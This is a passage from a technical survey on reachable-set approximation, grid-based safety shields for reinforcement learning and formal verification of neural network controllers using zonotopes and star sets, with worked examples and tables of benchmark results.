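To measure tightness, they divide the width of the inner set by the width of the reachable set along each axis and report the smallest ratio. They compared their program with CORA, a toolbox that includes Kochdumper and Althoff's method:

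| System | Variables | Time, Ren | Time, CORA | Ratio, Ren | Ratio, CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic oscillator | 2 | 24 s | 37 s | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Rössler | 3 | 28 s | 37 s | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Lotka–Volterra | 4 | 10 s | 335 s | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Six water tanks | 6 | 51 s | 201 s | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Biological system I | 7 | 1.7 s | 126 s | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Biological system II | 9 | 72 s | 188 s | 0.95 | 0.88 |
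| Twelve water tanks | 12 | 236 s | 1,835 s | 0.77 | 0.56 |

The new method was faster on every system and tighter on all but one. Over longer time spans, it still computed inner sets for all seven systems, while CORA could not compute any. But its sets became looser on six of the seven, because each step starts from the previous inner set, so whatever one step cuts off is also missing from later steps. On the first biological system, extending the time span from 0.2 to 1.3 reduced the ratio from 0.96 to 0.41 and increased the computing time to 463 seconds.

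These ratios make the sets look tighter than they are. They rely on a reachable-set width estimated from 1,000 simulated end states, which may not include the extreme ones. Widths are also a poor guide to volume in many dimensions. If the inner set for the water tanks had 0.77 of the true width in each of its twelve dimensions, it would have only about 4 per cent of the true volume. An obstacle in the remaining 96 per cent would leave the case undecided.

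The boundary argument holds only when each starting state has a single future, so it does not apply directly when disturbances can vary. A program can instead hold the disturbance at one allowed value and compute an inner set for that case. Every state in that set is reachable, but the set leaves out states that only other disturbances lead to. In *Inner Approximations of Reachable Sets for Nonlinear Systems using the Minkowski Difference*, Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and Althoff compute inner sets for nonlinear systems without computing an outer set first.

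### Polynomial bounds on the value function

Hamilton-Jacobi programs store the value function on a grid, and numerical error can make the stored values too high or too low. In *Relaxing The Hamilton Jacobi Bellman Equation To Construct Inner And Outer Bounds*, Jones and Peet (2019) instead look for two polynomials, one guaranteed to lie above the value function and the other below it.

Take a system $\dot x = f(x)$ and a target set of states with $g(x) \le 1$. The task is to find the states from which the system is in the target at time $T$. Suppose a polynomial $V_u(x, t)$ satisfies

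$$\frac{\partial V_u}{\partial t} + \nabla_x V_u \cdot f \le 0, \qquad V_u(x, T) \ge g(x)$$

By the first condition, $V_u$ never increases along a trajectory, so

$$V_u(x(0), 0) \ \ge\ V_u(x(T), T) \ \ge\ g(x(T))$$

The trajectory from any state $x$ with $V_u(x, 0) \le 1$ therefore ends in the target, so these states form an inner set. Reversing both inequalities gives a second polynomial, $V_l$, and the states with $V_l(x, 0) \le 1$ form an outer set. To find the states reachable from a starting set, the program reverses the dynamics and uses the starting set as the target.

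The program enforces the inequalities by writing certain polynomials as sums of squares, which can't be negative. This turns the search into a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem. Among all valid pairs of a given degree, the program minimises the total difference between $V_u$ and $V_l$, which is a form of the gap. In several two-variable examples, including the Van der Pol oscillator with polynomials of degree four, Jones and Peet found the distance between the two sets negligible.

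With variable inputs, the gap between the inner and outer bounds may not close even for polynomials of very high degree. Jones and Peet want to find the states from which some input leads to the target. But they require the inequality for $V_u$ to hold for every input, so their inner set contains only states from which all inputs lead to the target. In their example with a variable input, they show only the outer bound.

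### When the inner set is the certificate

If the input is a disturbance, a shield needs exactly this stricter condition. The shield can use an inner approximation of the states that can be kept safe under every disturbance as its proof of safety.

Xue, Fränzle and Zhan (2018), in *Inner-Approximating Reachable Sets for Polynomial Systems with Time-Varying Uncertainties*, compute such sets for systems with polynomial dynamics. They look for the starting states from which every disturbance history keeps the system within its limits until time $T$ and brings it into a target region. Let $g$ be positive where the system breaks a limit, and let $l$ be positive outside the target. With $d$ for the disturbance history, the value function is

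$$u(x) = \sup_{d}\ \max\Big\{\, l(x(T)),\ \max_{s \in [0,T]} g(x(s), s) \Big\}$$

A state has the required property exactly when $u(x) \le 0$. Any polynomial that lies above $u$ gives an inner set, and Xue and colleagues find such a polynomial by solving a single semidefinite program. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the volume of the true set's interior that the inner sets miss shrinks to zero as the polynomial's degree increases.

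This model has no control input, so to use the method in a shield, a designer would fix a backup controller as part of the dynamics and choose a target region where the system can remain safely. The method avoids the grid, but high-degree polynomials still require a lot of computation. A polynomial of degree eight in six state variables and time has 6,435 coefficients, and with twelve state variables it has about 200,000.

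For a linear system with discrete steps, the Minkowski difference gives the backward step exactly. If $K$ is the set of states that are safe after the step and $W$ is the disturbance set, the states from which the system is certain to land in $K$ are those with

$$\Phi x \in K \ominus W$$

If $K$ runs from −1 to 1, the disturbance is at most 0.2 and $\Phi$ halves the state, then $\Phi x$ must be between −0.8 and 0.8, so $x$ must be between −1.6 and 1.6. A program that overestimates $W$ gets a smaller set, which is still sound. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) covers the continuous-time case.

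Two-sided bounds on the safe set give three verdicts. A state in the inner set is safe, a state outside the outer set can't be kept safe, and a state between the two is undecided. The braking car, for example, can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s. Suppose a computation proves that the car can stop within 12.5 metres, the distance needed at 4 m/s², and that it can't stop within 8.3 metres, the distance needed at 6 m/s². Then the car is certainly safe at 15 metres from the obstacle and certainly can't stop in time at 8 metres. At 11 metres it could stop, but the shield can't prove that it could.

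A shield that uses both kinds of bound accepts an action only if the outer set of next states lies within the inner set of safe states, so the losses from the two approximations add up. Suppose the action is to drive on at 10 m/s for 0.1 seconds, and the outer set allows for 1.2 metres of travel instead of the actual 1 metre. The shield requires 13.7 metres of clear road, although 11 would be enough. Of the 2.7 extra metres, 2.5 come from the inner bound on the safe set, so computing the next position more precisely would recover only 0.2.

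## Grid-based shields for continuous systems, 2015 to 2026

The first shields, from 2015 and 2017, worked on finite models. Cars, drones and power converters have continuous states, so designers usually build such shields for them by dividing the state space into a rectangular grid and solving the safety game on its cells. This makes the game finite, but rounding every state to a cell also makes the shield block safe actions, and on some grids it blocks all of them.

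### From states to cells

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, use the standard rule for building the finite model. It has a transition from cell $C$ to cell $C'$ under action $a$ if any state in $C$ can reach any state in $C'$ in one step:

$$C \xrightarrow{a} C' \iff \text{there are } s \in C,\ s' \in C' \text{ such that } a \text{ can take the system from } s \text{ to } s'$$

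The program then solves the safety game, starting with the cells that contain only safe states. The resulting shield is sound because the model has a transition for every step the real system can take.

The program has to find these transitions for every pair of cell and action, but it often can't compute them exactly. To stay sound, it can compute a set that contains every state the cell may move to, then add a transition to each cell that this set touches. SCOTS, a program from 2016, moves the centre of the cell one step and draws a box around the result, large enough to contain every point where the cell's other states may land. The box is loose when a step rotates or shears the cell, so the model may include transitions to cells that no state in the original cell can reach in one step. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper,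 Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) describes a tighter test that uses the box to rule out most cells quickly, then checks the remaining ones against a polytope.

Some recent shields require the designer to supply the finite model. The program in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from one that keeps only the features relevant to the safety rule. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) includes a runway test in which the model of an aircraft has 16 states: one for each combination of five sideways errors and three heading errors, and one for failure. The guarantees apply to this finite model, and extending them to the aircraft would require a separate bound on the abstraction's error.

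### Paths that no trajectory follows

Even if each step in a model is possible in the real system, the model can contain paths that are not. In effect, the model lets the state jump to any other point in its cell after every step. A car that moves 10 centimetres per step can therefore cross three one-metre cells in three steps in the model.

This rounding is a form of wrapping, because the grid encloses the moved set in all the cells it touches. But the surplus builds up differently from that of Moore's boxes. A new box can add surplus in proportion to the size of the set, while rounding to cells adds at most one cell diagonal, however large the set is. In $d$ dimensions, cells of width $h$ have a diagonal of $h\sqrt{d}$. If one step stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, no state on a path of $k$ steps is further from a real one than

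$$h\sqrt{d}\,\left(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}\right)$$

If $L$ is below 1, this sum never exceeds $h\sqrt{d}/(1-L)$, so the designer can make the model as accurate as desired by shrinking the cells. For stable systems with no periodic motion, *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) proves that refinement can remove any cycle that rounding creates.

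If $L$ is 1, as it is for a rotation, the bound grows by one cell diagonal at every step. A shield has to keep the system safe forever, so $k$ has no upper limit. Smaller cells may only delay the failure, unless the controller can push the state back by more than the rounding error.

### A rotation on a grid

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which rounding eliminates the whole winning region. The state circles the origin at one radian per second, and the program samples it every 1.2 seconds. There is only one action. A disc-shaped obstacle lies at the origin, and every state outside the disc is safe because it stays at the same distance from the origin.

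One step moves the state as follows:

$$(x, y) \;\mapsto\; (0.36x + 0.93y,\ -0.93x + 0.36y)$$

The grid has 16 unit cells and covers the square from −2 to 2. Suppose the disc is small. The game then removes the cells like this:

1. The four cells that meet at the origin overlap the disc, so they are unsafe from the start.
2. Eight cells share an edge with this central block. One of them contains states next to (0, 1), which move to about (0.93, 0.36), inside the block. Each of the other seven has similar states, so all eight become unsafe.
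3. The four corner cells remain. States next to (1, 1) move to about (1.29, −0.57), which is in one of the eight cells just removed. By symmetry, all four corner cells go too.

The winning region is empty, even if the obstacle is the size of a pinhead.

Brorholt and colleagues remark that a finer grid could still work, because safety matters only at the sampling times. For this rotation, however, a finer square grid with a corner at the origin does not help. With half-unit cells, a path can start next to (1.5, 0) and jump at each step to the innermost corner of its new cell. Its distance from the origin falls from 1.5 to 1.12, 0.71 and 0.5, and the fourth step leads into a cell that touches the origin.

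The same happens at any resolution, for every cell with states less than 2 units from the origin. A turn of 1.2 radians never moves a grid corner, other than the origin, onto a grid line. The states next to a cell's innermost corner therefore land inside another cell, whose innermost corner is closer to the origin. A finite grid has finitely many corners, so the path must eventually reach the centre.

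The solution is to describe each state by its angle and its distance $r$ from the origin. A step then changes the angle by 1.2 radians and does not change $r$, so every transition leads to a cell with the same range of distances. If a cell border lies at the radius of the disc, the game removes exactly the states in the obstacle. The model still rounds the angle, but this does no harm because whether a state is in the disc depends only on $r$.

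### What a finer grid costs

Finer cells do help in many other systems, where the motion contracts or the controller can correct the rounding error. Peper, Gast and colleagues (2026), in *$S^3$*, measured how much. They took systems with a fixed controller and calculated what share of the states that truly meet a requirement could be certified with the finite model. In one test, a vehicle with a position and a heading had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving the area. They compared three ways of arranging the cells:

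| Method | Certified with 125,000 cells | Time | Certified with 1,000,000 cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shape for all cells, chosen to reduce transitions | 22% | 143 s | 81% | 1,128 s |
| Individually adjusted grid lines | 25% | 140 s | 79% | 1,098 s |
| Splitting cells along spurious counterexamples | 23% | 1,924 s | 45% | 4,262 s |

Peper and colleagues developed a method that estimates how far the model's paths deviate from real ones over a few steps and moves the grid lines to reduce this distance.

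With the first two methods, doubling the resolution in all three variables multiplied both the number of cells and the computing time by about eight. With six variables, the same doubling would multiply the number of cells by 64. Even with a million cells, about a fifth of the good states remained uncertified. Some of this loss may come from the requirement to reach a goal, because the finite model may allow the vehicle to stay in one cell forever, which violates that requirement but not a pure safety rule.

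This growth in the number of cells still limits shields. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) restricts its method to discrete state spaces and to continuous ones with few variables.

### The bouncing ball

The 2023 paper by Brorholt and colleagues shows how demanding a sound grid shield can be even with two variables. In its example, a player must keep a ball bouncing and decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit it. A hit sends the ball downward, but works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The ball keeps between 85 and 97 per cent of its speed at each bounce. The player loses if the ball is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at no more than 1 m/s.

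For a sound shield, the researchers computed the transitions with JuliaReach, a program for reachability analysis. For a faster version, they simulated a few evenly spaced states from each cell, assuming the worst outcome wherever chance was involved, and added a transition to every cell that a simulation reached. These are some of their results, with cell widths in metres and metres per second:

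| Cell width | Transitions from | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | JuliaReach | not given | no shield found |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | start state rejected |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | sound shield |
| 0.02 | 4 samples per cell | 1 min 50 s | shield, but with an unsafe run |
| 0.02 | 16 samples per cell | 2 min 14 s | shield, no unsafe run found |
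| 0.01 | 16 samples per cell | 19 min | shield, no unsafe run found |

The finer grid has 3.6 million cells. With two actions, that makes about 7.2 million reachability problems, so the 41-hour run took about 0.02 seconds per problem. These problems are easier than for most systems because the ball's motion between bounces is linear.

The two JuliaReach runs with cells of 0.01 differed only in time step. The rejection at a step of 0.002 therefore came from overly conservative reachable sets, and halving the step removed it. The cause is less clear with cells of 0.02. The sampled model still produced a shield with 256 samples per cell, which suggests that the cell size alone did not cause the rejection, but the samples may have missed some transitions.

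Where both methods found a shield, the shields largely agreed, though the JuliaReach version was slightly more cautious. But the evidence that the sampled shield is safe is only statistical. The researchers let an agent choose at random among the allowed actions for a million runs and saw no failure. At 99 per cent confidence, this limits that agent's chance of an unsafe run to about five in a million. A trained agent may spend more time in states where the shield has a gap.

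### Coordinates that follow the motion

Brorholt and colleagues (2024) apply the idea behind the polar grid to three control problems and prove that changing coordinates keeps the shield sound. To find a cell's successors, the program maps the cell back to the original coordinates, applies the real dynamics and maps the result into the new coordinates. If several states share the same new coordinates, the program has to consider them all, which can add successors that the actual state would not reach but cannot leave out a dangerous one. A poorly chosen transformation can therefore make the shield reject more safe actions, but it cannot make the shield allow unsafe ones. This guarantee requires the program to find all the successors, but in the experiments it looked for them by sampling.

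| System | Original grid | Time | Transformed grid | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 cells | 2 min 41 s | 27,300 cells | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 cells | not given | 650 cells | 1.3 s |
| Cart and pole | 900 cells | 0.5 s | 400 cells | 0.2 s |

The *satellite* circles the origin and must stay within 2 units of it while avoiding several discs. Every 0.05 seconds, it can keep its distance from the origin or increase or reduce it by 1 per cent. On the original grid, the shield blocked a wide zone around the central obstacle, although a satellite there could safely have continued on its circle. The total cell count implies 420 cells per side, each about 0.0095 units wide. At 0.3 units from the origin, steering outward gains only 0.003 units per step, less than the width of a cell, so rounding can cancel the gain. With polar coordinates, the blocked zone fits the obstacle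 tightly.

For the *bouncing ball*, the new coordinates are velocity $v$ and energy per kilogram, where $p$ is the height:

$$E = 9.81\,p + \tfrac12 v^2$$

Energy stays constant while the ball is in the air, but rounding on a grid of heights and velocities can change it at every step. When the ball moves at 10 m/s, a cell 0.02 wide in each variable covers an energy range of about 0.4. A fall from 7 metres takes about 12 steps, during which rounding could remove up to 4 of the ball's 69 units of energy in the model. Using energy as a coordinate removes this error. The other coordinate should be velocity, because height and energy together don't show whether the ball is rising or falling. When the researchers tried height and energy, every cell became unsafe.

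The paper compares this shield's 1.3 seconds with the 19 minutes from 2023, but the 2023 run used the grid of 3.6 million cells, not the one with 520,000 cells.

The *cart and pole* have no such constant. The controller pushes the cart left or right every 0.02 seconds and must keep the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. A grid of 20 by 20 cells for the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$ leaves no safe cell. The researchers stopped the game on this grid after three rounds, before rounding had removed every cell, and looked at the shape of the remaining region. Its upper and lower borders curved in the same way, so the researchers fitted a cubic polynomial $q(\theta)$ to the line midway between them and replaced $\omega$ with $\omega - q(\theta)$, which flattened the borders. In the new coordinates, 20 by 20 cells were enough.

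They also trained agents under each shield. The satellite earns a reward for each destination it visits, while the other two agents try to keep a cost low. These are the average results for agents that learned in the original coordinates:

| System | No shield | Original grid | Transformed grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (higher is better) | 1.123 | 0.786 | 1.499 |
| Bouncing ball (lower is better) | 39.9 | 37.6 | 36.6 |
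| Cart and pole (lower is better) | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

On the satellite, the original shield reduced the reward by 30 per cent, which fits with the wide blocked zone around the centre. But these results do not isolate the effect of permissiveness, because Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye so that the plotted shields looked similar, and neither shield allows everything that the other does. Agents with the transformed shield also did better than agents without a shield. Since an agent without a shield may take any action, that advantage must come from how the agents learned, for example because shielded agents had fewer options to explore.

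How much the shield's refusals reduce performance also depends on training. In a 2023 car-following test, an agent trained with the shield from the start had a 39 per cent lower cost than one given the same shield only after training.

### What samples miss

Sampling can miss real transitions. For example, if a step triples the state and the cells are one unit wide, the cell from 0 to 1 leads to all states from 0 to 3. With one sample at each end of the cell, the program finds the transitions to the first and third cells but not the one to the second. If the second cell contains an obstacle, the shield may allow this action even though a third of the starting states lead into that cell. A sample in the middle would find the missing transition.

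The transitions that sampling misses can also hide the effect of the extra ones the grid adds. In the 2023 tests, a shield had to keep a voltage converter within half a volt of its target. With cells of 0.05 and two samples per dimension, the program found a shield that passed a million test runs. With three or four samples per dimension, it found more transitions and rejected the start state. The grid was too coarse for a shield, and the program had found one with two samples only because it missed some transitions. With cells of 0.02, it found a shield for all three sample counts.

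*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) turned the method into an automatic tool. Users describe a system in the modelling language of Uppaal, an existing verification program, and specify a safety rule and a grid. The tool places samples evenly across each cell, including its edges. The 2023 version also covered random effects systematically, but this required manual work for each model. Uppaal Coshy instead draws random outcomes and repeats each simulation as many times as the user specifies, so it may miss rare outcomes.

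For the bouncing ball, the tool took 218 seconds to build a shield with 1,430,000 cells. Half of those cells represent a ball that has already stopped. A second program merged neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions into 2,972 rectangular regions. Merging saves memory without changing which actions the shield allows, but it can't replace the fine grid, because a coarser grid made the shield less permissive or left no safe cells. With energy as a coordinate, the tool needed only 1,300 cells and 5 seconds.

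The edge of the grid can also cause refusals. The ball has no obvious top speed, so a fast ball may exceed the velocities that the grid covers. If the user treats velocities outside the grid as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already fast. Treating them as safe allows the hit but leaves what happens afterwards unchecked.

The guide by Peper and colleagues shows how to bound the transitions that random sampling has missed. Suppose the program draws $N$ random states and sees $c_1$ transitions exactly once. With a confidence of $1 - \delta$, the chance that another random state would reveal a new transition is then at most

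$$\frac{c_1}{N} + \left(2\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{3}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{N}}$$

In their example, 12 transitions appear once in 10,000 samples, so the bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 9 per cent. Reducing it to 0.1 per cent would take at least 85 million samples. The bound applies only to states drawn evenly from the whole space, but a controller may keep returning to the few places where the model is wrong.

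### Counting unseen transitions as possible

A more cautious method allows for transitions that have not been observed. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems with unknown transition probabilities. The method uses samples to compute a range for each probability in a finite abstraction. The shield must then keep the risk of a violation below a chosen limit, even for the worst probabilities within these ranges.

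If a transition never occurs in 100 samples, its probability could still be as high as 3.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence for that one transition. After 20,000 samples the limit is about 0.02 per cent, but it never reaches zero, so samples alone can't prove that a transition is impossible. One solution is to assume that every real transition has at least some minimum probability. Once the transitions already seen leave less than that minimum unaccounted for, there can't be another.

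Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound for the real system, which may have infinitely many states, if the ranges contain the true probabilities. The shield may still reject safe behaviour. They also prove that the best safe behaviour remains available in the limit, but this proof assumes that each sequence of cells and actions corresponds to only one sequence of real states. On a grid, that assumption fails if a continuous disturbance can move the system to different points in the same cell. The best action may then depend on which point the system is at, as it did for the robot on the narrow path, but the shield does not distinguish between points in a cell.

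They tested the method on media streaming, a grid world and a version of Pac-Man. With few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the risk limit. As the number of samples grew, the agents' rewards approached those under a shield built from the true probabilities. Agents under a shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned high rewards early on, but frequently broke the safety limit. Because the method learns the probabilities of finite models, these results show the effects of having too little data and don't measure the effects of rounding continuous states to cells.

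### A shield without cells

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the grid by protecting a neural network with a much simpler controller. One of their examples is an inverted pendulum with angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$. A search finds a formula that imitates the network and is simple enough to verify:

$$a = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega$$

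A solver then looks for a polynomial $E$ that is positive in every unsafe state and zero or negative in every starting state, and that never increases while the simple controller is running. From any state with $E \le 0$, the simple controller can therefore keep the pendulum safe forever. The shield accepts the network's action if the next state also has $E \le 0$, and otherwise uses the simple controller's action.

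The polynomial replaces the table of cells. The region it describes leaves out some safe states, as with other shields that rely on one backup controller, and its shape must also be one the solver can find. For the pendulum, the region was much smaller than the permitted range of 90 degrees either way, but the network stayed inside it in every simulation, so the shield never intervened.

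## Star sets and systems with neural network controllers, 2016 to 2026

The shield of Zhu and colleagues checks each action of a neural network without analysing the network. To verify in advance that a network keeps a system safe, a program needs a set that contains every output the network can give for a set of states. Star sets suit this task well, although researchers first used them for linear systems.

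### From simulations to star sets

A *star set* has a centre $c$ and basis vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$, whose coefficients satisfy stated constraints, usually linear:

$$\{\, c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \ :\ C\alpha \le d \,\}$$

If the only constraints are that each coefficient lies between −1 and 1, the star set is a zonotope. Further constraints can cut pieces off the zonotope, so a star set can represent any convex polytope.

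In 2016, Parasara Sridhar Duggirala and Mahesh Viswanathan used star sets to verify linear systems from a few simulations. The program simulates the system once from the star set's center $c$ and once from each point $c + v_i$, where the $v_i$ are its basis vectors. If there are no disturbances and these runs end at $c'$ and $c' + v_i'$, the state that started at $c + \sum \alpha_i v_i$ ends at $c' + \sum \alpha_i v_i'$. The coefficients $\alpha_i$ and their constraints stay the same. For a system with ten variables, eleven simulations therefore give the whole reachable set at each simulated time, apart from numerical error.

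### Splitting at each unit

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies an *activation function* to every coordinate separately. Each of these coordinates is a *unit*. The most common activation function in this research is the ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

In 2019, Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues used star sets to compute the exact set of outputs of a ReLU network. The matrix step in each layer changes only the star set's centre and basis vectors. The program then finds the range of the input to each unit. If the range is entirely positive, the unit changes nothing, and if it is entirely negative, the program sets that coordinate to zero. If the range includes both signs, the program splits the set at zero, leaves the positive part unchanged and sets the coordinate to zero throughout the negative part.

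Suppose a unit's input is $x = 0.5 + 1.5\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, so $x$ runs from −1 to 2. The output is $x$ for $\alpha \ge -1/3$ and 0 for $\alpha \le -1/3$. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that such a split only adds a constraint on the coefficients.

When a unit splits a set, both parts go on to the next unit, which may split each again. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) gives a worst case of $2^v$ sets for a network with $v$ units. A small controller with two layers of 25 units could produce about $10^{15}$ sets.

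Many networks stay far below this limit, because most units may keep the same sign over a small input set. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports tests on ACAS Xu, a family of networks with 300 units each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The exact star method was on average almost 19 times as fast as Reluplex, an earlier exact solver. An approximate star method, which keeps a single set, was about 118 times as fast as Reluplex.

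### Boxes, zonotopes and triangles

To avoid splitting, the program encloses the graph of the ReLU in a simple shape. Let the unit's input run from $l$ to $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. The graph consists of two line segments, so its area is zero, and the area of the enclosing shape is a rough measure of the surplus. These are three common choices:

| Shape | Area | Area for inputs from −1 to 2 |
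|---|---|---|
| Box | $u(u - l)$ | 6 |
| Zonotope | $-ul$ | 2 |
| Triangle | $-ul/2$ | 1 |

The *box* allows any output from 0 to 2 for any input, so it discards the connection between input and output. The *zonotope* is a parallelogram around the line $y = \tfrac23 x + \tfrac13$ that extends $\tfrac13$ above and below it. It keeps the general trend, but at $x = -1$ it allows outputs down to $-\tfrac23$, though a ReLU's output is never negative. The *triangle*, with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2), is the smallest convex set that contains the graph.

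A zonotope can't represent the triangle, because a triangle is not centrally symmetric. A star set can. According to *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), the program adds one new variable for the unit's output and constrains it to the triangle, so that a whole layer produces one set instead of many. The constraints are

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u(x - l)}{u - l}$$

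These constraints slow later steps because the program has to solve linear optimisation problems to find the exact range of the next unit's input, whereas for a zonotope it adds absolute values. *NNV* (2020) describes a verification program of the same name and reports a version of the star method that solves as few of these problems as possible. NNV can also use a *relaxed* star set, which *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes as looser than the triangle version by an amount the user chooses.

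A curved shape can be tighter than the triangle. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, enclose the same graph in a band around a parabola:

$$y = 0.25x^2 + 0.5x + 0.125 \pm 0.125$$

The band is 0.25 high and 3 wide, so its area is 0.75. The formula contains $x^2$, so the program needs sets that can represent products and powers.

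### When the controller no longer corrects

In a feedback loop, a program can bound the network's output exactly and still get a useless result. Take the system $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k$ with the control $u = -0.5x$. A network with two ReLU units can compute this control:

$$u = -0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

Each step halves the state. If $x$ starts between −1 and 1, it is between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step and within 0.001 of zero after ten.

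Suppose one program computes the exact range of the control, −0.5 to 0.5, and passes it to a second program that updates the state. The second program has to pair every control in this range with every state, including a control of +0.5 with a state of 1, although the network gives that control only at −1. The computed set grows to ±1.5 after one step and ±2.25 after two, so a check with a safety limit of 2 rejects this stable system at the second step.

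This is the dependency problem again, with the state in the place of the shared time $t$ in the two-car example. Here it repeats at every control step. If the program instead keeps the state and the control as functions of the same factors, even approximate bounds on the two units are good enough:

| Treatment of the network | Growth per step | Half-width after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact output range, no link to the state | 1.5 | 57.7 |
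| Zonotope for each unit, link kept | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Triangle for each unit, link kept | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| True system | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Zonotopes represent the control as $-0.5x$ plus an error of up to a quarter of the set's half-width, so the computed set still shrinks, but more slowly than it should. Triangles give exact bounds in this example.

Trapiello and colleagues describe several programs that lose the link when they pass a set from one tool to another. One is NNV for nonlinear systems, which uses star sets for the controller and the toolbox CORA for the system it controls. Kochdumper and colleagues note that with exact methods, the number of sets grows so fast over many control steps that early programs had to merge them into convex hulls or boxes, which often led to large over-approximations.

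A constrained zonotope is a zonotope whose factors must satisfy linear equations, and it is a special case of a star set. For linear systems, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, keep the link between the state and the control by adding the generators that belong to the same factor. A Minkowski sum would instead join the two lists of generators. In the example above, the state has the generator 1 and the control has the generator −0.5. Adding the generators gives a half-width of 0.5, while joining the lists gives 1.5.

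They tested this on an object with a position and a velocity, controlled by a three-layer network for five steps. The error in this table is the excess size of the last set relative to the exact one:

| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained zonotopes, exact splitting | 1.2 s | 0 |
| Constrained zonotopes, triangles | 0.32 s | 0.8 |
| Linear bounds | 0.03 s | 330 |
| Linear bounds, starting set divided | 0.89 s | 19 |
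| Quadratic constraints | 56 s | 207 |
| Quadratic constraints, starting set divided | 2,049 s | 11 |

According to Trapiello and colleagues, the method with linear bounds accounts for the interaction between state and controller within a step but loses the dependence from one step to the next. In this test, Zhang and Xu also placed an unsafe region near the object's path. Both of their versions proved that the object would avoid it, while the undivided versions of the two other methods did not.

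The triangle version adds four variables and three equations for every unit whose input can have either sign. A controller with 50 such units could add 200 variables per control step, so longer runs require order reduction.

### Polynomial zonotopes through the network

Kochdumper and colleagues also keep the link for nonlinear systems. They use polynomial zonotopes, whose factors can be multiplied together and raised to powers. For each unit, their program finds the range of the input, fits a quadratic function to the activation function on that range, and applies the quadratic to the current set. It then bounds the error of the fit and adds that bound as an interval. This also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, which level off at both ends.

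The resulting control set has the same dependent factors as the state set. The program stacks the two sets, so each state stays paired with its own control, up to the error terms. It holds the control constant until the next control step and moves the combined set with Althoff's 2013 method, which keeps the quadratic terms of the dynamics.

They compared their program with results that the developers of other programs had published. TORA is a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight, and B1 and B2 are small test systems:

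| System | Variables | Activation | Polynomial zonotopes | Other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | ReLU | 13 s | Sherlock 30 s, JuliaReach 2,040 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | ReLU | 3 s | JuliaReach 93 s, Sherlock 526 s |
| Airplane | 12 | ReLU | 7 s | JuliaReach 29 s, Sherlock not verified |
| Cruise control | 6 | hyperbolic tangent | 2 s | POLAR 312 s, Verisig 2.0 1,512 s, two others not verified |
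| B1 | 2 | hyperbolic tangent | 8 s | POLAR 25 s, Verisig 2.0 48 s, two others not verified |
| B2 | 2 | hyperbolic tangent | not verified | POLAR 3 s, three others not verified |

The times come from different computers, but that can't explain a more than 150-fold difference on TORA. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute JuliaReach's slower results to dependencies it loses when it encloses Taylor models in zonotopes. They attribute the slower results of POLAR and Verisig 2.0 to Taylor models whose error intervals grow quickly. Their own method still failed on B2, so preserving these dependencies does not guarantee a verdict.

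The quadratic functions also make the formulas longer at every layer. For the six-layer ACAS Xu networks, the program used quadratics only in the first two layers and straight lines in the rest, and split the input set where necessary. It verified each of the five problems shown in the paper in under half a second. In the published competition results used for comparison, NNV verified only one of the five.

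### Labels for every uncertain quantity

Trapiello and colleagues use plain zonotopes for most of their tests but give every factor a permanent label, so that shared factors cancel as in affine arithmetic. They call the result a *symbolic zonotope*. A *symbolic polynotope* also allows products and powers.

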